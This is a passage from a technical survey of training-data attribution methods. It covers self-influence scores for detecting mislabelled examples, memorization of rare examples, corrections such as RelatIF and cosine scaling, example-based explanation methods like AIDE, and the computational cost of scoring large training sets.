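Suppose 500 training photographs of cats are labelled "cat" and one more is labelled "truck". Removing one of the 500 barely changes the model's prediction for it, because the other 499 still train the model to predict "cat". No other photograph trains the model to call the mislabelled cat a truck, and the 500 train it to predict "cat" instead. The mislabelled photograph's gradient therefore stays large for much of training, and a model trained without that photograph would label it "cat". A correctly labelled photograph can have just as little support from the other examples, for instance if it shows the only hairless cat in the data.

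To find label errors, one scores every training example on itself, sorts the scores, and has a person inspect the examples from the top. This requires no test data and no trusted labels. For the five-point regression, with the same two checkpoints as before, the scores are:

| x | Loss after training | Influence-function estimate | TracIn | Actual rise in loss after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
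| 1 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 6.56 | 35.77 |

Sorting by loss puts x = 4 first, and sorting by the influence function puts x = 1 first. TracIn puts the outlier first, but partly by luck. If the outlier's label were 10, it would be harmless, yet its TracIn score would be 40.4, because the line predicts 0 at the first checkpoint and a larger label gives a larger gradient there.

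### Finding deliberately flipped labels

Koh and Liang tested the procedure on 4,147 emails, using a logistic regression that predicted from word counts whether each email was spam. They flipped a random 10 percent of the labels, then simulated an inspector who checked the emails in ranked order and corrected any flipped label. Checking in random order would find about a tenth of the errors for every tenth of the emails checked, while a perfect order would find them all within the first tenth. Sorting by training loss was meant to improve on random order. Over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels, self-influence found the errors faster than sorting by loss.

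Self-influence can detect mislabelled and atypical examples better than loss, perhaps because it accounts for leverage. A model can fit a mislabelled spam email with rare words by adjusting the weights of those words, which leaves the email with a low loss. The inverse Hessian still raises the email's self-influence score because few other emails contain those words.

To make the errors harder to find, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues trained a network on correct CIFAR-10 labels, then gave 10 percent of the images the wrong label to which this network assigned the highest probability. A network trained on the altered data fitted 99.6 percent of the training labels, so it must have fitted at least 96 percent of the wrong ones. Its test accuracy was 87.0 percent, compared with 93.4 percent for the network trained on correct labels.

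The first 20 percent of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 percent of the mislabelled images, while the first 20 percent of the rankings from influence functions and representer points contained less than 50 percent. Someone checking that part of TracIn's ranking would inspect 10,000 images and find over 4,000 of the 5,000 errors, so at least half of the images inspected would be correctly labelled. TracIn also performed best on MNIST, where the network was small enough for both TracIn and influence functions to use all its parameters.

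TracIn's advantage probably comes from using earlier checkpoints, saved before the network had fitted the wrong labels. The errors ranked near the top also varied by checkpoint, with more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th and more mislabelled trucks at the 150th. But Pruthi and colleagues did not compare TracIn with loss, and averaging the loss over the same checkpoints might have found many of the same errors.

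More recent tests show smaller differences between attribution methods. *f-INE* (2025) reports that its method performed about as well as TracIn when 20 percent of MNIST labels were randomly wrong. The method outperformed influence functions by 3.83 percent on average and TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, by 13.85 percent. *Integrated Influence* (2025) found similar AUROCs for all the methods it compared on sets of 1,000 images with 10 percent of labels flipped.

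Some of the reported accuracy may also depend on tuning. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) rescales self-influence scores before ranking them. The rescaling uses the top 10 training examples for one network and the top 100 for another, because those settings detected errors best. Someone cleaning a real data set couldn't choose the setting this way because they wouldn't know which labels were wrong.

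### Outlying gradients and cheaper detectors

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, drop the Hessian and look for training examples with unusual gradients. They argue that when the influence formula is summed over a fixed set of queries, the queries' gradients and the inverse Hessian are the same for every training example, so only the example's own gradient can separate harmful examples from helpful ones. If most training examples are helpful, the harmful ones should be a minority with unusual gradients.

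The method computes one gradient per training example, applies an ordinary outlier detector to the gradients, removes a chosen number of examples and retrains the model. Chhabra and colleagues try isolation forest and two measures of gradient length, the L1 norm (the sum of the entries' absolute values) and the L2 norm (Euclidean length). Sorting examples by the L2 norm gives the same order as TracIn self-influence with a single checkpoint.

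The weak step is using how unusual an example is to judge whether it is harmful. The method drops the factors that determine which gradient directions are harmful, and a rare, correct example can have an unusual gradient that points in a helpful direction.

Some detectors take less computation because they need only the model's output probabilities. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes two scores from confident learning, a family of methods for finding label errors. Self-confidence is the probability the model gives the recorded label, and the margin compares this with the probability of another label. With the usual classification loss, sorting by self-confidence is the same as sorting by loss. Another detector, Area Under Margin, tracks the margin during training.

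Chhabra and colleagues compared their method with confidence scores on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of the CIFAR image sets with labelling errors made by human annotators. CIFAR-10N has three sets of labels, with error rates of about 9, 17 and 40 percent. The table gives test accuracy in percent after removal and retraining, averaged over five runs.

| Basis for removal | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N |
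|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 90.87 | 89.17 | 82.27 | 57.36 |
| Best of three confidence scores | 91.38 | 90.09 | 83.65 | 60.94 |
| Best of two self-influence scores with a Hessian | 92.07 | 89.81 | 83.15 | 60.56 |
| Gradient length, L1 | 91.86 | 90.66 | 84.20 | 60.32 |
| Gradient length, L2 | 92.21 | 90.25 | 82.99 | 61.40 |
| Isolation forest on gradients | 91.36 | 90.20 | 83.72 | 60.99 |

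Hessian-based self-influence beat the best confidence score in only one of the four settings. An outlying-gradient method had the highest accuracy in every setting, but it was not always the same method, and a user would have to choose one in advance. Each of the three outlying-gradient methods lost to the best confidence score in one setting. Isolation forest stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of the best confidence score in all four, so most of the benefit was available from output probabilities alone.

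In a smaller test, the more accurate detector led to a worse model. Chhabra and colleagues trained a network on 250 points in two interlocking crescents, 20 of them mislabelled. Gradient length correctly classified 98 percent of the points as mislabelled or not, and isolation forest 96 percent. The network trained on all the points had 90 percent accuracy on 100 test points. Retraining without the points each detector flagged gave 87 percent accuracy for gradient length and 96 percent for isolation forest. Evidently, removing a few correct points can affect the model more than finding additional errors.

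For language data, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on four text-classification tasks after flipping 20 percent of the labels. For each method, they kept the 70 percent of examples it rated most beneficial. Isolation forest on gradients gave the best results on three tasks and tied with Hessian-based self-influence on the fourth. The comparison covered only influence methods, so it doesn't show whether self-confidence would have done as well on text.

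Cross-validation is a direct alternative to estimating self-influence. It measures each example's loss under a model trained without that example. To do this, one splits the data into, say, five groups, trains five models that each omit one group, and records each model's loss on the examples it omitted. With one point per group, the losses for the five-point data are 2.40, 0.11, 0.38, 2.25 and 36, and the loss of 36 clearly identifies the outlier.

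### Rare examples that look like errors

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured self-influence by retraining on a large scale. Their memorization score for a training example is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on }i\mid i\text{ in training}]-\Pr[\text{correct on }i\mid i\text{ left out}]$$

where "correct" means that the model gives the recorded label, even if that label is wrong. The probabilities are over the randomness of training. Omitting one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a data set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70 percent of the data, so that every model provided evidence about every example. They used 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet.

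Of 4,000 models, about 2,800 are trained on a given image and about 1,200 are not. If 98 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second predict its recorded label, its self-influence score is 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. Networks fit most of their training data, so the first figure is usually close to 100 percent. The score is then roughly the error rate on that image among models trained without it, much as in cross-validation.

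About 32 percent of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. Those scoring near 1 were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled images. Removing all the images that scored 0.3 or more lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. As a group, the images that a self-influence detector would flag therefore contributed more to test accuracy than randomly chosen ones.

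Feldman and Zhang then searched for pairs in which a training image with a memorization score of at least 0.25 raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 appeared in only one pair.

On CIFAR-100, the same search found 888 such test images. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on those test images fell from 72.14 to 45.38 percent. Overall accuracy fell by 2.54 points, 2.38 of which came from the 888 images.

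These results support Feldman's long tail theory. Real data contain many rare subgroups, and a training set may include only one member of some of them. A learner can't distinguish that member from a labelling error, since the other data predict neither label. It therefore has to memorize both kinds of example to do well on the rare subgroups.

Part of the benefit comes from flaws in the test sets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80 percent of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar subjects in separate photographs.

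A shortcut that retrained only the last layer found almost no memorization. Only 38 CIFAR-100 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was retrained. The features came from a network that had already trained on every image, and they placed memorized images near others with the same label. The same effect may help explain why last-layer influence functions found fewer errors than TracIn, which includes checkpoints saved before much of the memorization happened.

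### Deleting what the scores flag

If inspection shows that a flagged example has a wrong label, the label needs correcting, as in Koh and Liang's simulation. A rare but correct example should usually stay in the training set. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) found that even MNIST without added errors has high-scoring digits that are distorted or resemble another digit. The right label for some of these digits is debatable.

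Automatic deletion is most likely to harm under-represented groups. Feldman and Zhang warn that limiting memorization disproportionately affects these groups, and deleting the examples a model must memorize has much the same effect.

In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) tested deletion on language tasks by removing the training examples with the highest self-influence and retraining. F1 measures the overlap between predicted and correct answers, and BLEU measures the overlap between a translation and a reference translation.

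| Training data | Test data | Removed | Result with all data | Result after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 10% | F1 80.17 | F1 76.96 |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 10% | F1 63.97 | F1 63.06 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 5% | F1 20.55 | F1 23.52 |
| Wikipedia comments | Wikipedia comments | 5% | Accuracy 92.61 | Accuracy 93.15 |
| Paracrawl translations | News translations | 90% | BLEU 21.36 | BLEU 30.45 |

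Removing examples lowered performance on the two question-answering sets when the test data came from the same source as the training data. It helped most on Paracrawl, a very noisy collection of 100 million sentence pairs from the web, where removing nine tenths of the pairs worked best. These results are somewhat biased in favour of removal, because Bejan and colleagues tried scores from the first layers, the last layers and all layers, and reported the best.

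Bejan and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the flagged examples. They grouped the data by self-influence, and throughout training an algorithm chose which group to draw from next based on how much the model was learning. This raised BLEU to 31.38 on Paracrawl and F1 to 64.33 on Natural Questions, the latter slightly above the result with all the data. Unlike deletion, this method allowed the algorithm to return to an unusual group when it was useful.

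### Real label errors and repeatable rankings

Artificial errors can make self-influence look better than it is. Bejan and colleagues shuffled the labels of 10 percent of Natural Questions and found 94 percent of these errors in the top 30 percent of the self-influence ranking. But the top 20 percent contained only 29 percent of the errors, not much more than the 20 percent expected from a random order. Bejan and colleagues suggest that outliers already in the data ranked highest.

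Among 205 examples that experts had checked, none of those with wrong labels were in the top 20 percent, and most were in the middle or near the bottom. The sample is small, but the difference from the artificial errors is large.

One likely reason is that people repeat the same mistakes. If annotators often choose the same wrong sort of answer to a certain kind of question, the wrong examples support each other, so removing one changes little. Leave-one-out scores missed the duplicated outlier in the five-point regression for the same reason. Randomly flipped labels rarely support each other in this way.

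Scoring training examples by their influence on other inputs may help detect label errors that support each other. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) measures how much each training example contributes to mistakes on test data. On MNIST and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, examples with flipped labels tended to increase the loss on misclassified test cases, while most others reduced it. Unlike self-influence, this method requires reliable test labels.

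Self-influence rankings are fairly repeatable if the model stays the same. Bejan and colleagues fine-tuned LongT5, a language model for long texts, on Natural Questions twice, changing the batch size, data order and random starting values. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 78 to 88 percent of their examples, depending on the method and layers. Unrelated rankings would share about 10 percent. On Paracrawl, the overlap was 41 to 65 percent. An earlier study of influence between different examples found at most 33 percent overlap.

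Changing the model made the rankings less consistent. Between LongT5 models with 220 million and 770 million parameters, the overlap was 68 percent with scores from the first layers and 42 percent with scores from the last. The last layers had given the highest overlap between two runs of the same model, so agreement across random seeds doesn't guarantee agreement across models. Feldman and Zhang found more consistent memorization scores across four image networks, with larger differences between networks that were further apart in accuracy. However, each of their scores was an average over thousands of models.

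A repeatable ranking can still be inaccurate. Two runs can agree on which examples are unusual, yet both rank the Natural Questions examples with wrong answers near the bottom.

### Using influence to judge new inputs

A new input has no leave-one-out self-influence because it wasn't in the training set. *TracInAD* (Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues, 2022) instead averages the TracIn influence of randomly chosen training examples on the new input. The model is a variational autoencoder, which compresses an input and tries to reconstruct it. Its loss compares the reconstruction with the input, so a new input doesn't need a label.

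The autoencoder trains only on normal data. Learning to reconstruct one normal record should help it reconstruct others, so training examples should have clearly positive influence on a new normal input. An anomaly follows a different pattern, so the training examples should have weak or negative influence on it.

Thimonier and colleagues tested TracInAD on medical and computer-network records, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed anomalies and false alarms. On thyroid records, TracInAD scored 77.6, compared with 76.8 for the best existing methods, but its standard deviation across runs was 5.4. On one set of network records it scored 98.8, close to the best result of 99.2. On another it scored 82.1, compared with 99.4 for the best existing method. Thimonier and colleagues suggest that TracInAD does better than the underlying model's own anomaly score when the model is good and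 worse when it is poor.

Like TracInAD, neighbour and prototype detectors treat weak scores as a sign of an outlier, whereas self-influence treats large ones that way. These detectors compare an input with other examples, while self-influence comes from the diagonal of the score table and depends on the size of an example's own gradient. The use of gradients alone doesn't explain the difference, since TracInAD uses them too.

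Detecting outliers by weak influence can fail because an inner product depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as their directions. Suppose we train the straight line only on the four normal points and use two checkpoints, one where it predicts 0 everywhere and one where it fits the four points exactly. With a step size of 0.001, the average influence of the four points on any one of them is at most 0.52, but their average influence on the outlier (10, 4) is 1.24. TracInAD would therefore rate the outlier as more normal than every normal point. Dividing each inner product by the lengths of both gradients would remove the effect of length, but the scores would no longer estimate how much training changed the loss.

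## Why outliers dominate explanations, and what the corrections cost

In the TracInAD example, a long gradient made an outlier look normal. Long gradients also distort explanations. Class outliers, the training examples whose labels the trained model fits badly, tend to have long gradients because the gradient grows with the prediction error.

Suppose a query has the gradient (1, 0), a typical training example has (0.9, 0.1) and an outlier has (3, 4). The typical example's gradient points almost the same way as the query's, but their inner product is only 0.9. The outlier's inner product with the query is 3, so the outlier comes first in the explanation.

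The outlier also comes first for a query with the gradient (0, 1), which has nothing in common with the other query. Dividing each inner product by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine, which puts a typical example first for each query.

| Training example | Inner product with (1, 0) | Cosine | Inner product with (0, 1) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
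| Typical, (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Outlier, (3, 4) | 3 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.80 |

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured this repetition on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each of 10,000 test images, they found the training image that influence functions rated most helpful. Only 2,704 different training images came up on MNIST and 2,279 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST model gave the labels of those 2,704 images an average probability of 0.168, so it misclassified most of them.

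### Dividing by the effect on the whole model

Barshan and colleagues' correction, RelatIF, limits how far a single example may move the model. It selects the training example whose change in weight can alter the query's loss the most without moving the parameters by more than a distance δ.

A change of ε in the weight of an example with gradient g moves the parameters by $\varepsilon\|H^{-1}g\|$, so the largest change allowed is $\delta/\|H^{-1}g\|$. The query's loss changes by ε times the influence I(z, q). Since δ is the same for every example, the examples can be ranked by

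$$\frac{|I(z,q)|}{\|H^{-1}g\|}$$

If δ is 0.1 and we ignore the Hessian, the outlier's weight in the example above can change by only 0.02, which changes the query's loss by 0.06. The typical example's weight can change by 0.11, which changes the loss by 0.10.

A second version of RelatIF limits the expected squared change in the loss instead of the movement of the parameters. The score is then

$$\frac{|I(z,q)|}{\sqrt{|I(z,z)|}}$$

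The denominator is the square root of the training example's self-influence, the same score used to detect atypical examples. Dividing by it therefore ranks those examples lower as explanations.

For the five-point regression, the residual of the training example cancels out of this formula, leaving, up to a constant, $|h(z,x_i)|/\sqrt{h_i}$, the hat-matrix weight divided by the square root of the leverage. At the query x = 3, the five training examples have values 0.42, 0.45, 0.47, 0.45 and 0.08. The example at x = 3 now ranks first and the outlier last, so the corrected ranking finds a case comparable to the query but no longer identifies the source of the error.

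The same cancellation happens in two-class logistic regression, because the prediction error is also a single number. Only its sign remains, so a badly wrong label counts no more than a slightly doubtful one.

On MNIST, RelatIF returned between 8,582 and 8,776 different top examples for the 10,000 queries, depending on the version. The model gave these examples' labels an average probability of at least 0.929. Barshan and colleagues then took 100 random test images, removed the top training example for each and retrained the logistic regression.

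| Method that chose the example | Change in the query's loss | Movement of the parameters | Change in loss over the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF, limit on parameters | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| RelatIF, limit on loss | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

RelatIF's examples had about four fifths of the effect on the query and less than a tenth of the effect on the rest of the training set. They also affected the query more than its nearest neighbours did, but these differences are uncertain because the standard errors for the change in the query's loss were 0.0023 to 0.0028.

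One network guessed the language of surnames and correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. To explain this prediction, influence functions returned Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Nasikan" and "Jugai", while RelatIF returned Russian names ending in "kov". RelatIF can also help explain errors. When an image network mistook a red truck for a car, RelatIF returned red cars of a similar shape and shade.

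### Gradients of unit length

A simpler correction is to scale every gradient to length 1 before taking inner products, which gives the cosine. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) found that influence functions and two related gradient scores selected training examples with extremely long gradients, and that the cosine worked better on several criteria. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows that the cosine and RelatIF rank examples similarly when damping is large, because the damping outweighs the curvature.

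Language-model research now often uses the cosine. *Influcoder* (2026) uses it to keep texts with large gradients from getting too much weight. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes how LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, uses it to stop long answers from dominating.

Scaling gradients to unit length can improve results substantially. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched 365 million web passages for those that most influenced a language model's answers to 5,415 factual prompts. For 1.5 percent of the prompts, the top ten passages ranked by plain inner products included one that supported the fact. Using unit-length gradients raised this to 39.3 percent. Without the scaling, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages.

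Chang and colleagues also trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage. Passages chosen by inner product raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.04 percentage points, while those chosen by cosine raised it by 1.95 points. This is surprising because inner product favors passages with long gradients, which should move the model further. Chang and colleagues conclude that the scaling in cosine similarity removes noise as well as making the results more specific to the query.

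Scaling gradients to unit length doesn't remove every example that recurs across queries. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), which examines music-generating models, notes that an example can score highly everywhere because its gradient is long or because it points in a direction that the queries share. A training example with the gradient (0.7, 0.7) has a cosine of 0.71 with both queries above, whatever its length. Chang and colleagues had this problem with passages that mostly resembled the wording of the prompts. They reduced the weight of about 1,000 of some 65,000 gradient components, choosing those common to the prompts, and the share of prompts with a supporting passage rose to 51.5 percent.

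Scaling can also favour texts that contain very little. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) examined the ten most influential sentences for each factual query in a model trained on Wikipedia. Of these sentences, 22 percent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most fragments mentioned a correct name but did not state the fact. The researchers attribute this to unit length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

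This could happen if, for example, a mention of Buenos Aires adds (1, 0) to a text's gradient, and the rest of the text adds (0, 0.2) in a fragment and (0, 2) in a full sentence. For a query with the gradient (1, 0), both inner products are 1, but the cosine is 0.98 for the fragment and 0.45 for the sentence. The full sentence has a lower cosine because it also taught the model something else. Comparing the share of fragments with and without scaling would test whether this is the whole cause.

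### Labelling rules that the correction hides

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, tested whether suppressing outliers also removes useful explanations. They compared influence functions, RelatIF, TracIn and datamodels. A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts a model's output for one query based on which examples the model was trained on. It is fitted using many models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and its coefficients are the attribution scores.

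They judged the explanations on three properties:

- Relevance is the average similarity between a query and the examples in its explanation. They used the cosine similarity of feature vectors from a pretrained network.
- Distinguishability is how much explanations differ between queries. One measure, overlap, is the number of examples two explanations share divided by the number of different examples in both. Explanations {A, B} and {A, C} have an overlap of 1/3. Another measure, the active domain, counts how many different training examples the method ever uses.
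- Correctness is whether the explanation reveals a labelling rule that the model is known to have learned. It is the share of examples in the explanation that meet the rule's condition, averaged over queries that also meet it.

To measure correctness, Nematov and colleagues planted three rules in a collection of text messages labelled as spam or "ham" (not spam). The first rule made French messages spam. The second made messages spam if they had fewer than 30 characters and included a question mark. The third made messages with four digits in a row ham. Some messages broke each rule, so a good explanation should include both messages that follow the rule and messages that break it. The models gave the answer the rule required for 83, 85 and 92 percent of the relevant test messages.

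With two examples per explanation, the results were:

| Method | Relevance | Active domain | Overlap | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Datamodels | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| RelatIF | 0.74 | 0.366 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

RelatIF gave the most relevant and most varied explanations, but they rarely revealed the rule. Even with ten examples, its correctness was 0.30, compared with 0.40 for TracIn and 0.82 for influence functions.

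Nematov and colleagues attribute this to the high loss on the messages that matter, especially the rule breakers. *AIDE* (2024), which uses the same three rules, reports adding 88 French messages labelled spam, which follow the rule, and 22 labelled ham, which break it. Suppose the model gives every French message an 80 percent chance of being spam. Its error is then 0.2 on the rule followers and 0.8 on the rule breakers, but only 0.01 on an ordinary message classified correctly with 99 percent confidence. If the feature vectors have equal length, the rule breakers' gradients are 80 times as long as the ordinary message's.

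RelatIF cancels that advantage, so the French messages have to rank highly on gradient direction alone. Ordinary spam may match a French query just as well if the last layers of the network represent "spam" more strongly than "French". RelatIF's formula does not exclude high-loss examples, although Nematov and colleagues say that it does. An outlier still comes first when its direction is the best match. For example, a query with the gradient (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 1.00 with the outlier (3, 4) and 0.68 with the typical example (0.9, 0.1).

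The correctness measure may also overstate how well influence functions perform. It covers only queries that meet the rule's condition, so a method that returned the same two French messages for every query would score 1.00 on the French rule. Relevance has the opposite bias, since a nearest-neighbour search on the same feature vectors would get the highest possible score.

The evidence for a trade-off is also indirect. The relevance, active domain and overlap figures come from a small set of photographs of dogs and fish, while the correctness figures come from the text messages. So no method has its relevance and correctness measured on the same data. The published active domains fall as explanations get longer, which could not happen if they were shares of a fixed training set. They are probably shares of all the positions in the explanations.

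### Choosing examples that support and oppose the prediction

AIDE is Nematov and colleagues' alternative to suppressing outliers. It keeps an influential outlier if it resembles the query, and it shows examples in up to four groups:

| Group | Influence on the prediction | Label compared with the query's |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Positive | Same |
| Support by contrast | Positive | Different |
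| Oppose | Negative | Different |
| Oppose by contrast | Negative | Same |

AIDE shows the two supporting groups for a prediction that seems correct, the "support" and "oppose" groups for an ambiguous query, and all four groups for a wrong prediction.

AIDE first discards examples with ordinary influence scores. It keeps only those more than three interquartile ranges above the upper quartile or below the lower one, a standard rule for finding outliers in a list of numbers. Within each group, it then looks for the set E of k examples that maximizes

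$$\sum_{z\in E}\bigl(0.2\,|I(z,q)|+0.8\,P(z,q)\bigr)+0.5\,D(E)$$

P is the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of the example and the query. D is the diversity of the set, defined as 1 minus the average similarity between its members. AIDE adds examples one at a time, always choosing the one that increases the total most.

If influence runs from 0 to 1, an outlier with an influence of 1.0 and a similarity of 0.3 contributes 0.44, while a typical example with an influence of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.82. If the query resembles the outlier more closely, with a similarity of 0.9, the outlier contributes 0.92 and ranks first.

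Nematov and colleagues measured correctness separately for the messages that follow each rule and those that break it. Each cell gives correctness first for the messages that follow the rule, then for those that break it.

| Method | French | Short question | Four digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.87 |
| Influence functions | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
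| Datamodels | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| RelatIF | 0.59 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.10 | 0.31 / 0.15 |
| TracIn | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.31 |

AIDE's lead over influence functions comes mainly from the rule about short questions. The methods were close on the other two rules, and influence functions found slightly more of the French rule breakers. Nematov and colleagues chose AIDE's weights by experiment, which may also have helped it.

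They also tested whether similar queries get similar explanations, using 2,000 pairs of text messages. AIDE and RelatIF did about equally well. Influence functions and datamodels did worse because the same outliers appeared in explanations for dissimilar messages. So on these data, AIDE avoided much of the repetition without hiding the rules.

AIDE's main drawback is the amount a user has to read. Thirty-three volunteers rated its explanations, and between 60 and 81 percent, depending on their expertise and the kind of prediction, agreed that the groups of examples other than "support" improved their understanding. The volunteers saw no competing method, and their ratings don't show whether they understood the model better. Nematov and colleagues tested AIDE only with two classes. With more classes, "different label" could cover many unrelated ones, or each class would need its own groups.

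### When an outlier is the right explanation

An outlier is often the right explanation for someone trying to repair a model. The four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data were unusual patients, and they explained why the model misclassified other children. Getting the same training examples for several queries can also be informative if the queries share an error, as the misclassified antelopes in Yeh and colleagues' paper did.

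Ambiguous queries may also need ambiguous examples. One text message in the AIDE experiments was a joke that in 40 years there would be thousands of old ladies with tattoos. It wasn't clearly an advertisement or an ordinary personal message, but the model correctly labelled it spam. The supporting examples included similar witty observations labelled spam, which suggested that the annotators had treated such messages as spam. Typical advertisements would have been easier to recognise as spam but would not have explained this label.

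An outlier can be a good explanation when the query is also rare. If a query shows a hairless cat, the only hairless cat in the training data explains the prediction well, however high its self-influence.

An outlier is more likely to be noise when it appears in the explanations for many queries that share neither its subject nor an error. Nematov and colleagues' popularity measure, the share of explanations in which a training example appears, can identify such outliers. A developer could inspect them once instead of seeing them in every explanation. Popularity doesn't show whether a label is wrong, so a person still has to check it.

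Barshan and colleagues suggest that a data scientist with suspect training data may want to check both influence functions and RelatIF. In the five-point regression, though, both methods rank the outlier last for the query x = 3, so the data scientist would find it only with the exact leave-one-out score.

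## The cost of scoring a whole training set

Estimating attribution scores from one trained network avoids retraining it for every training example, but it still takes computation, and the computational demands differ between explanation and outlier detection.

Scoring a training set of 5 million sentences for a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2 model, can require retraining, a gradient for every sentence, multiplication by the inverse Hessian, storage, and a search for each query. Prototype networks avoid most of this by comparing a query with only about a hundred images, but they require replacing the model.

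### Retraining on subsets

Leave-one-out scoring would take 5,000,001 training runs. The Shapley value, which averages an example's effect over every possible subset of the other examples, would take far more. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) gives the number as $2^n$ training runs for n examples, which is 32 for the five-point regression and more than a million billion for 50 examples.

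In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels, which are fitted to a sample of the subsets instead. A datamodel has one coefficient per training example plus a constant, so CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, gives 50,001 unknowns. Each trained model supplies one equation per query. A unique least-squares fit therefore takes at least 50,001 models, though fewer can be enough if most coefficients are close to zero. Feldman and Zhang could use 4,000 models on CIFAR-100 because they compared average accuracy with and without each image rather than solving for all the coefficients together.

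Retraining takes the same amount of compute for one query as for a million, because the finished models work for any new input. The same models also give every training example's self-influence. But reusing them requires storage, and 4,000 copies of the 124-million-parameter model would fill about 1 terabyte at 2 bytes per parameter.

### One gradient per training example

Gradient methods train the model once and then compute a gradient for each training example. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimate that computing gradients for an entire pretraining corpus would cost as much as the pretraining itself, then millions of dollars. Unless the gradients are saved or shared between queries, each new query would cost that much again.

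Outlier detection uses each sentence's gradient only once, so a program can compute the gradient, calculate the sentence's self-influence, and then discard the gradient. Explaining predictions requires the gradients of all 5 million sentences for every new query.

Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. One was to compute gradients for only the 10,000 training texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This saves a lot of computation, but it misses texts that influenced the model without sharing the query's vocabulary, which were the cases that interested them most.

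The other approach was to collect many queries and score them all in one pass over the training data. This requires a lot of memory because each query has a gradient as large as the model. Grosse and colleagues compressed each layer's query gradient to a matrix of rank 32, which can be stored as 32 pairs of vectors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces 4 million numbers with 160,000. Hundreds of queries then fit in memory, and the compression changed the scores very little.

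### Why self-influence takes more inverse-Hessian products

The Hessian of the 124-million-parameter model has about 15 million billion entries, which would take 31 petabytes at 2 bytes each, so programs only compute the product of its inverse with one gradient at a time. How many such products they need depends on the order of multiplication in

$$\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

To explain a query, a program can multiply the inverse Hessian by the query's gradient once, then take the inner product of the result with each training gradient. Explaining 100 queries therefore takes 100 inverse-Hessian products, regardless of the training set's size. Self-influence uses a training sentence's own gradient on both sides of the inverse Hessian, so each sentence needs its own product. Checking 5 million sentences for label errors takes 5 million products.

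If a method factors the Hessian once and uses the result to rescale every gradient, each score then takes only an ordinary inner product to compute. Suppose the curvature is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, with no interaction between them. Dividing each gradient's entries by the square roots of the curvatures, 2 and 1, turns a training gradient of (2, 3) into (1, 3) and a query gradient of (4, 1) into (2, 1). The inner product of the rescaled gradients is 5, the same score that the inverse-Hessian formula gives for the original gradients. The training example's self-influence is the squared length of (1, 3), or 10.

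Iterative solvers don't factor anything. They approach each inverse-Hessian product by multiplying repeatedly by the Hessian itself, which a program can do without forming the matrix. Every such multiplication takes at least as much work as computing a gradient. The conjugate gradient method, a standard solver, is designed to use the Hessian of the whole training set at each step. LiSSA, the solver that Koh and Liang found more practical, uses small random batches. For a gradient v and a small constant α, its steps are

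$$r_0=v,\qquad r_j=v+(I-\alpha H)\,r_{j-1}$$

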